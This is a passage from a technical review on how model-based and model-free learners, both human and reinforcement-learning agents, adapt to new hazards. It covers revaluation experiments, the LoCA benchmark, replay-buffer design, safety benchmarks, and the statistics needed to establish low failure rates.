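Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, gave 15 people a task in which two successive choices led to a coloured coin marked with 0, 1, 2 or 4 painful shocks. On some trials, a white box on the screen meant that the coin brought the number of shocks marked on it. On others, the box was red, yellow or blue, and any coin of a different colour brought 4 shocks. A red coin marked 0 was therefore the best outcome under a white box but one of the worst under a yellow box. The box's colour changed at random from trial to trial, so people had to keep working out which choices to make.

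When the researchers fitted learning models to the choices, people seemed to rely more on planning under the coloured boxes and more on stored values under the white one. This is some evidence that both kinds of learning contribute to avoiding pain. However, the same three colours kept recurring, so people could have formed a separate habit for each. The researchers varied the probabilities linking choices to coins partly to make such habits less useful. Also, the model used to separate planning from habit allowed only those two explanations.

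Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, examined people's first responses in a virtual reality study of escape. People walked around a room-sized space picking fruit while animals and other threats attacked them. A shelter stood 5 metres behind the fruit bush. In the revaluation part of the experiment, 30 people first learned in a tutorial without predators that objects could not get through a force shield around them, even after it became invisible. A panther then attacked, sometimes while they had the shield and sometimes while they did not.

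On first exposure, people ran to the shelter in 3.3 per cent of attacks with the shield and 80 per cent without it, so they did not need repeated encounters inside the shield to learn that running was pointless. Other reactions changed less. When the panther came, shielded people still looked around more than they did with no threat present (45 degrees of head movement per second against 26) and picked fruit more slowly. Sporrer and colleagues take this as a sign that simpler stored values may control these reactions, though watching the panther is also an easy way to check that the shield works.

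The tutorial allows another explanation. People had felt safe inside the shield while objects flew at them, and might have carried that feeling over to the panther without predicting its attack. Another part of the study makes this less likely to be a general explanation. The researchers told people that some panthers would stop attacking if the person raised both hands, and put up a sign when such a panther might appear. On the first trial with the sign, nobody ran to the shelter, compared with 87 per cent without it. No earlier experience in the game could have taught them to respond to the sign this way, but the instruction told them what to do, so they had little to work out.

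In both parts the news made a threat less dangerous. The robot has to cope with the reverse, where something it has done safely many times becomes dangerous. The closest human match is the last phase of the three experiments in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* (Stemerding, Gerlicher and colleagues, 2026). A total of 131 people saw two symbols on a screen, one of which could be followed by a shock to the wrist. The researchers measured sweating through the skin's electrical conductance, and startle through the strength of the eye blink after a loud noise.

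After six trials with each symbol, the researchers reduced the danger. In Experiment 1, people read that the shock would now be weak. In Experiment 2, the experimenter removed the electrodes without saying anything, and in Experiment 3, the experimenter removed them and a message explained that no shock was possible. Six trials later, the researchers restored the danger with another message or by re-attaching the electrodes. They looked at the first trial of each phase, before anyone could learn from a new outcome.

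When the danger decreased, skin responses to the symbols immediately stopped differing in Experiments 1 and 3, though the result was less clear in Experiment 2. Startle responses still differed in Experiments 1 and 2, as expected if they relied on stored values. But many people in a pilot study had kept expecting shocks after the electrodes came off, so doubt about the message could explain this equally well. In Experiment 3, where the message left less room for doubt, the difference in startle also disappeared.

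When the danger returned, both responses rose immediately in all three experiments. In Experiments 2 and 3 the last phase contained no shocks, so purely model-free learning predicts no rise. Much of the increase was general alarm, however, since startle rose for both symbols in Experiments 2 and 3, and so did the skin response in Experiment 3. The timid robot behaves in the same way, and a test with a single ledge could not distinguish it from a robot that had understood the news. People had also felt the shock before, whereas the robot has never hit the floor, and the startle response is a blink, not a decision about what to do. A simple model in which responses drift over time also explained the data better than a mixture of the two kinds of learning, once the comparison penalised extra parameters.

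### The same test for machines

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues turned the animal experiment into a test for learning programs. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2, and a one-way passage around T1 that the agent cannot leave once inside. Training has three phases:

1. T1 is worth 4 and T2 is worth 2. The agent trains everywhere until it has learned to head for T1 from most places.
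2. T1 drops to 1. The agent starts every episode inside the one-way passage, so it discovers the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, with T1 still worth 1.

An agent that uses its model well will head for T2 as soon as phase 3 begins. Van Seijen and colleagues measure how far an agent falls short of this by pausing training at intervals, starting the agent roughly midway between the goals and recording the fraction f of trials in which it reaches T2 in time. The LoCA regret is the sum of (1 − f) times the number of training steps between these checks. An agent that fails every trial for 10,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 10,000.

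The table gives results on a small grid. Sarsa is a model-free method related to Q-learning.

| Method | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| Learned model, full planning | 0 |
| Learned model, full planning, learning ten times more slowly | 0 |
| Learned model, updates only the current state's value | 1.7 |
| Sarsa | 14.9 |
| Learned model that predicts five steps ahead under the agent's own policy | 34.8 |
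| Q-learning | 39.5 |

Learning speed made no difference to the full planner, which is what a test of planning should show. But the five-step model did almost as badly as Q-learning. It predicts where the agent will be after five steps of its usual behaviour, so in the middle of the grid it still predicted that the agent would walk to T1.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa and 0 for an ideal planner. MuZero clearly benefited from its model, but it still needed more practice on a simple task after learning everything relevant. They suspect that its predictions depend too much on its old policy, which fits He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's model is least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes.

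LoCA is easier than the missing-net case in one respect, because during phase 2 the agent collects the reduced reward at T1 many times, though it cannot practise the decision to go there. The equivalent for the robot would be to start in mid-air below the ledge and hit the floor many times. An agent could therefore pass LoCA and still be unable to use something it had seen but not experienced.

### Why PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed

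*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test to a pass or fail. An agent passes if its policy becomes nearly optimal across the whole environment during phase 2, while it is still training only near T1.

The first three planners tested were simple and learned the original task about equally fast, but only one passed. It used its model to update the values of states chosen at random, so the news about T1 gradually reached every part of the grid. The second updated only the state it was in, which during phase 2 was always near T1. The third predicted two steps ahead under its old policy. The two that failed earned less than Sarsa, which kept walking to T1 for a reward of 1 while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

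The researchers then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets, using camera images. Both did well in phase 1 but failed in phase 2 because of the replay buffer used to train their world models. When the researchers left the buffer alone, it was full of data from phase 1, in which T1 was still worth 4, so the model continued to overestimate T1. Emptying the buffer at the start of phase 2 let the model learn T1's new value, but it then forgot the rewards everywhere else because all its new data came from around T1.

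Stale data can greatly delay the robot's response to the danger at the ledge. Suppose its buffer contains 1,000 slips that ended in the net, and nothing in the images shows whether the net is there. A network trained on random samples will predict roughly the average outcome of a slip. Stepping forward is no longer worthwhile once that average falls below −8, since 0.2 × 8 = 0.8 × 2. The buffer therefore needs 87 records of slips with a reward of −100 before the robot turns back. A planner whose designers write the −100 into its reward function avoids part of this problem, but it must still learn that a slip now ends on the floor.

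An algorithm with a learned model can thus fail the test that psychologists use to detect model-based behaviour. "Model-based" describes how engineers built the algorithm, but whether it acts on news depends on how it stores data, which states it updates and what its predictions assume about its own policy. The label "model-free" can also mislead, since the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently capable agent has learned the dynamics it trained on. The theorem does not imply that the agent's policy will change when the net comes down.

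### Forgetting in the right place

Wan and colleagues got one method to pass the test on Mountain Car, a version of Dyna with a linear model in which learning about one state affects the predictions for only a few others. The neural-network version failed whatever the size of its buffer.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by changing which records the agent deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest records when it is full, whereas this one deletes the oldest record near the new one once that neighbourhood holds more than a set number. New data about T1 therefore replace only old data about T1. A network measures nearness, having learned from early random behaviour to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other.

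With this buffer, the neural version of Dyna passed on Mountain Car and on a small grid, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed on the arm task. DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1. With an ordinary large buffer it stayed at about 2.5, the average of the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1, which is still higher than the reward of 2 at T2. With a small buffer the model predicted T1's reward correctly but no longer did so for T2. On Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary one.

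These environments were easy to explore, the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and only the rewards changed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that if the dynamics changed as well, the measure of nearness would go out of date. A more basic limitation for hazards is that the method removes old records only when new ones arrive from the same neighbourhood. A robot that has seen the bare floor from below has new data about the floor, but may have no new data that count as near the edge.

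### Newer world models

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tests DreamerV3 on an easier problem than LoCA's, which is recovering from a change the agent experiences directly. Yang trained the agent to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. An agent that kept all its old data still performed poorly late in the test, with an average return of 256 under the stronger gravity and 173 with the weaker motors. Deleting all but the newest 10,000 records raised these figures to 459 and 467, still only about half the return before the change. The results come from one task, with three runs per condition.

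Deleting old data can also make performance worse. When Yang raised gravity by only half, the agent that kept everything recovered almost completely, to a return of about 900, while the one that deleted old data levelled off at about 716. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, which show that the effect of deleting old data depends heavily on whether the change lasts. The table gives DreamerV3's average return on the walking task over five runs. The diverse buffer keeps a broad mix of old and new experience.

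| Change | All data | Newest 10,000 records | Diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternately weak and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Keeping only recent data helped after a lasting change and hurt in the other two cases. With TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, discarding old data made almost no difference after a motor failed but still hurt when the old dynamics kept returning. A robot that deletes old records to forget the net may also delete its only records of hazards that remain. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that Dreamer's world model can keep learning from old data when only the agent's behaviour has changed, because the dynamics do not depend on the policy.

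In all these experiments, the agent learned about the change by acting under the new conditions, and took thousands of steps to adapt. On a real scale-model car, the agent in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to one isolated change in the car's dynamics. That may be fast enough for a worn motor, but it is too slow for the robot at the ledge, which has to act correctly from its first step.

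An accurate, up-to-date model doesn't help an agent that doesn't consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents built on language and vision models call a world model to predict an action's outcome. Most of the agents rarely called it, even after seeing demonstrations. The Llama models called it most often but gained little from it.

If a robot steps off the ledge in a revaluation test, its designer can find out which part failed by using the model to predict what happens after a slip there. If the predicted robot still lands in the net, the model has not learned that the net is gone, and the replay buffer is the first thing to check. If the predicted robot hits the floor, the next thing to check is the reward predicted for that outcome. If that is also correct, at −100, the planning is at fault, for example because the policy has not been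 trained in the model since the net was removed.

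## Choosing a method and testing it on withheld hazards

Designers have to choose a learning method before they have an agent to test. The choice depends on how serious a failure would be, whether a realistic simulator exists, what the agent can observe, how fast it must act, and what kind of new hazard it is likely to meet.

### Choosing how the agent learns

Model-free learning is a reasonable first choice if failures do no lasting damage or a simulator reproduces the hazard well. The agent will fail many times in training, but the finished policy acts quickly. According to a survey, *World Models* (2026), model-free agents make no multistep predictions and so avoid the errors that build up in them, but their policies are more tightly tied to the rewards used in training. The method therefore suits tasks whose rewards and penalties will stay the same.

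If a failure could wreck a real robot, a learned model is usually worth the extra work, because the robot can learn from fewer real-world interactions and predict a fall before risking one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says model-based methods matter because interaction is expensive, but warns that a world model does not replace a safety layer. The designer should also plan for a separate safety layer.

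If the danger may not be visible in the current view, the agent needs a memory. A recurrent latent world model has one, but a model-free agent can have one too, like the recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban. The world model's advantage is that it can learn to remember a warning sign before any sign has affected the reward.

Planning also takes computing time. The planner in *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, with five predictions per sequence. That makes 45,000 predictions per plan, whereas a trained policy runs its network once per action. To save time, the agent carried out all 25 steps of a plan before observing its surroundings again, which would be risky near a hazard. If planning takes too long, a designer can use the model only in training, as Dreamer does.

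When only the situation is new, the best choice is a model whose mechanics carry over from one place to another, together with a written test for failure. When the harm is new, the source of information about it matters more than the type of learner, although that information is easier to apply to predicted images than to a latent state like MuZero's. When the mechanics are new, no learning method supplies the missing knowledge. If somebody has thought of the mechanism, the designer can add it to a simulator. Otherwise, the designer has to rely on a filter that stops the robot in unfamiliar conditions.

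### What the common benchmarks measure

Many papers on safe reinforcement learning report results on Safety Gym, the 2019 suite by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, or on Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues published in 2023. In their navigation tasks, a simulated robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as forbidden areas, pillars and fragile vases. The layout changes between episodes, but the types of hazard stay the same, and the agent receives the cost signal for them throughout training. A good score therefore shows that an agent can handle familiar hazards in new arrangements, as in the unseen lava levels of Kenton and colleagues, but it is little evidence that the agent can handle a new harm or new mechanics.

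A claim that an agent generalises can also be based on tests with very mild changes. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests mild and severe changes separately. In its mild test, simulated robots train with target speeds between 0.5 and 2 times a base value, then face 100 new settings from the same range. Other tasks change the structure of the environment, and only these changes could produce new mechanics.

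*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) takes 32 scenes in which a robot arm works near a stationary hazard and makes the hazard move in six different ways. An agent that has trained only around stationary objects has not met these mechanics before. The benchmark counts any disturbance of the hazard as a collision, even if the robot never touched it, so it also records contacts separately. Testers need to settle such definitions in advance, because the same agents can rank differently under different definitions of a collision.

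### Withholding a kind of hazard

A stricter test removes one kind of hazard from everything the agent learns from, including recordings and simulations. What the tester removes depends on the kind of gap the test is about:

| Test | Missing from training | What every agent receives | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situation | Steps near a drop | Slips on level floor and the penalty for a drop | A painted edge on level floor |
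| New harm | Any cost for broken vases | Data on falling objects and a general rule about damage | A plastic cup that may fall |
| New mechanics | Slippery floors | The penalty for a drop and a chance to slip safely before reaching it | A shiny floor with good grip |

The third column is necessary because an agent with no information about a hazard can avoid it only by luck or general caution, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Before running the test, the tester should be able to name the information that would let an agent pass.

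Every method should receive the same data and the same information about penalties. If a planner is given a hand-written penalty of −100 and a Q-learning robot has to discover it by falling, the comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of being given the penalty. The model-free robot can use the penalty function too, for example to label its recorded states and train a danger classifier. The data budget should include any starting data, which was 4 million steps for Dyna-SAuR's walker.

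The tester then counts failures on first encounter, failures during training, false alarms on the harmless counterpart, and completed tasks. Each trained agent has only one first encounter, but in a simulator the tester can repeat it by saving the agent beforehand and restoring the copy after each trial. The test should also include several agents trained from different random starting points, since the tester can learn little about a method from 1,000 trials of one network.

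Results for *SafeLoop* (2026) show why no single measure is enough to judge a method. SafeLoop forecasts hazards and moves a robot arm back to an earlier position when it expects one. The original policy completed 59.4 per cent of tasks, with hazard rates of 20.8 per cent for the robot's body and 30.2 per cent for objects. SafeLoop completed 59.6 per cent of tasks and reduced the hazard rates to 5.2 and 6.8 per cent. A version without image input also had lower hazard rates than the original policy, at 14.6 and 21.9 per cent, but completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks. Hazard rates alone would make that version look like an improvement.

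### Familiar parts in new combinations

*AnyGoal* withholds combinations of familiar states and actions. In Push-T, one of its training tasks, an expert pushes a block to a target position. Nam and colleagues trained world models on recordings of the expert and tested them on Avoid-T, where the agent has to move around without disturbing the block. Each position and movement in Avoid-T is within the range of the recordings, but many combinations are rare because the expert usually heads for the block.

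The table gives the percentage of trials in which a planner using each model reached its goal. LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model learn their latent states from the recordings, while DINO-WM uses a pretrained image encoder. The model in the last column receives the true physical state instead of images.

| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Sensorimotor World Model | Model given the true state |
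|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training) | 84.7 | 74.0 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 11.3 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg (training) | 26.7 | 35.3 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 11.3 | 24.0 | 16.7 |

Since the model given the true state never failed on Avoid-T, the failures of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM probably come largely from how they represent images. Sensorimotor World Model also learns to infer which action caused each change, which may be why it did so well on Avoid-T. Every model in the table, including the one given the true state, did worse than in training on Stack-T and Extract-Peg, which require precise contact with an object.

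Nam and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut. If the expert always moves towards the block, a model can predict the recordings well by ignoring the action it receives as input and assuming that the agent will approach the block. When they gave one model different actions from the same state, its predictions changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was most uniform.

Such a shortcut would be dangerous at a ledge. If the robot turns back at the edge in every recording, the model may predict that it will turn back even when the planner proposes a forward step. The planner would then rate that step as safe. Testers can check for this before the robot moves by comparing the model's predictions for stepping forward and turning back.

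*AnyGoal* has two limitations as a test of hazard avoidance. An agent can pass Avoid-T after lightly knocking the block, because the benchmark doesn't count contacts and only requires the agent and the block to be close enough to their target positions at one moment in the trial. *AnyGoal* also includes no model-free agents, so it cannot show whether they would do better or worse.

### Novelty and surprise

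Some benchmarks change the rules after training. *NovGrid* (2022) introduces changes into small grid worlds. In an example from *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on. *NovelGym* (2024) sets out a procedure in which the agent trains, encounters a novelty, has time to adapt and is then tested again.

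A score taken after adaptation measures how well the agent recovers, and in these environments it can recover after any number of deaths. To test hazard avoidance, the tester could make a safe surface deadly, give the agent a clue, and count deaths on the first encounter. The original change, in which lava becomes safe, could then test for false alarms.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests what an agent has learned about its environment's rules. The agent first explores one of 43 grid worlds without rewards, then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, reach a target arrangement, or report when the rules changed. The score depends only on behaviour, so the same test works for agents with and without an explicit model. The 517 people tested did substantially better than five frontier AI models from 2025. The benchmark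 doesn't involve hazards, and the agent can reset the environment while exploring, whereas a robot on ice would also have to notice the change early enough to stop.

Researchers at Georgia Tech detect changes by measuring a world model's surprise, which is how far an observation departs from the model's prediction. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) flags a novelty when surprise exceeds a calculated limit, so designers do not have to set one by hand. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to reject observations that are probably corrupt. An agent with several sensors looks for a subset with consistent readings, while an agent with only one can temporarily rely on its model's predictions.

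*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tests its method in a driving simulator and in Safety-Gymnasium, with disturbances such as glare, jitter and blocked views, and reports that the method preserved performance relative to the baselines. For Cosmos, a world model that generates video, the average quality score was 0.810 with rejection and 0.755 without it. The improvement was about 12 per cent for jitter and glare but only about 3 per cent for blocked views.

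These experiments cover faulty sensors, not new hazards, and the two may call for opposite responses. An agent's first image of a hole in the floor may be as surprising as a corrupt image, but an agent that discards the image of the hole may walk into it. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious when its predictions fail, which is safer when the hole is real but causes needless stops when the camera is at fault. A useful test would mix sensor faults with real hazards and count how often the agent confuses them.

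### Accurate predictions and safe decisions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate prediction alone does not make a system safe. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a choice that matters for safety. Suppose the slip rate at the ledge is 20 per cent and the robot's model predicts 5 per cent. The model then values the forward step at −3.1 instead of −18.4, but the error is not decision-critical because the robot turns back either way. On a better floor with a slip rate of 3 per cent, a model that predicts 1 per cent is off by only 2 percentage points. This smaller error is decision-critical because the model values the step at +0.98 instead of −1.06, so the robot steps forward when it should turn back.

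*AnyGoal* reports that DriftWorld, a model that predicts images, had a 29 per cent lower short-term prediction error on Avoid-T than on Push-T, yet its planning success fell from 43.3 per cent to zero. The average error over a whole image can be low even when the model wrongly predicts the few pixels that matter.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving the learned model and an independent simulator the same starting state and candidate actions, then comparing how they rank the actions. For the robot that trained on carpet and now stands at a bare ledge, the model values stepping forward at +2, while an accurate simulator values it at −18.4. Turning back is worth 0, so following the model loses 18.4 points compared with turning back. The tester should also keep separate counts of dangerous actions the model rates as safe and safe actions it rates as dangerous. The comparison cannot reveal a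 safe action that the tester left out of the candidates.

A tester cannot tell from the accident alone why an agent failed. Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. The tester needs a record of the image, the inferred state, the predicted outcomes, their scores, the chosen action and the movement that followed to find that stage at the ledge. If the inferred state omits the drop, the fault lies in observation or memory. If the state includes the drop but the model predicts no slip, the prediction is wrong, possibly because the training data contained no slips. If the model predicts a fall but gives it a score of 0, the scoring is at fault. If the robot chooses to turn back but its motors respond too late, the fault is in execution.

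In a simulator, the tester can check the diagnosis by replacing one part of the agent with correct information from the simulator and repeating the trial. Nam and colleagues replaced images with the true state, and He and colleagues gave MuZero's search the true dynamics. A model-free agent has no separate predictions or scores to replace, so its failures are harder to trace. If a safety filter overrides the agent, the record should contain both the proposed and the executed action. Otherwise, a model trained on the record may learn to associate the result with an action the robot never took.

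Few studies trace an error from prediction to harm. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that uses one definition of a hazard across tests of the internal state, the ranking of untried actions, physical harm, timely intervention and the ability to undo a bad update.

### What a clean record proves

If a surface has a slip rate p, the chance of taking n independent steps without slipping is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below a limit p₀, the robot needs enough clean steps that a surface at the limit would produce such a record at most 5 per cent of the time:

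(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

The break-even slip rate at the ledge is 2/102, just under 2 per cent, so the robot needs 152 steps without a slip. It should take them on a level stretch of the same floor, where slipping is harmless. The robot that took 50 steps on carpet without slipping has shown only that the carpet's slip rate is below 5.8 per cent. That limit is too high to justify stepping forward, even at a carpeted ledge.

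A floor can fail this test and still be safe enough. With a slip rate of 1 per cent, stepping forward is worth +0.98, but the robot has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 152 steps without a slip. The tester could instead plan a 241-step test that allows one slip. But starting with the shorter test and extending it to 241 steps after a slip raises the chance of wrongly accepting a floor at the limit from 5 to 7.5 per cent.

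When there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. In Kim and colleagues' hotplate experiment, the better filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. To show that a robot fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trips without a failure. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of events, the amount of exposure and a confidence interval, because a small sample with no failures does not mean the failure rate is zero.

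The tester can save time by staging a known hazard. Suppose an icy ledge occurs on one trip in 10,000. If the robot survives 59 staged encounters, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of such encounters, or less than once per 200,000 trips. Showing this without staging would take about 600,000 ordinary trips. The calculation depends on knowing how often icy ledges occur and on staging them realistically.

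All these figures assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. If the robot takes its 152 steps while the floor is dry, they are no evidence of how it will behave when the floor is wet. Repeated trials with one kind of hazard also reveal little about other kinds. Suppose an agent avoids five withheld kinds of hazard in all 1,000 trials of each. The sample size for predicting how it will handle a sixth kind is closer to 5 than to 5,000. Even if the five were a random sample of all kinds, the result would be compatible with failing on up to 45 per cent of kinds. They are not a random sample, because somebody had to think of each one to include it.
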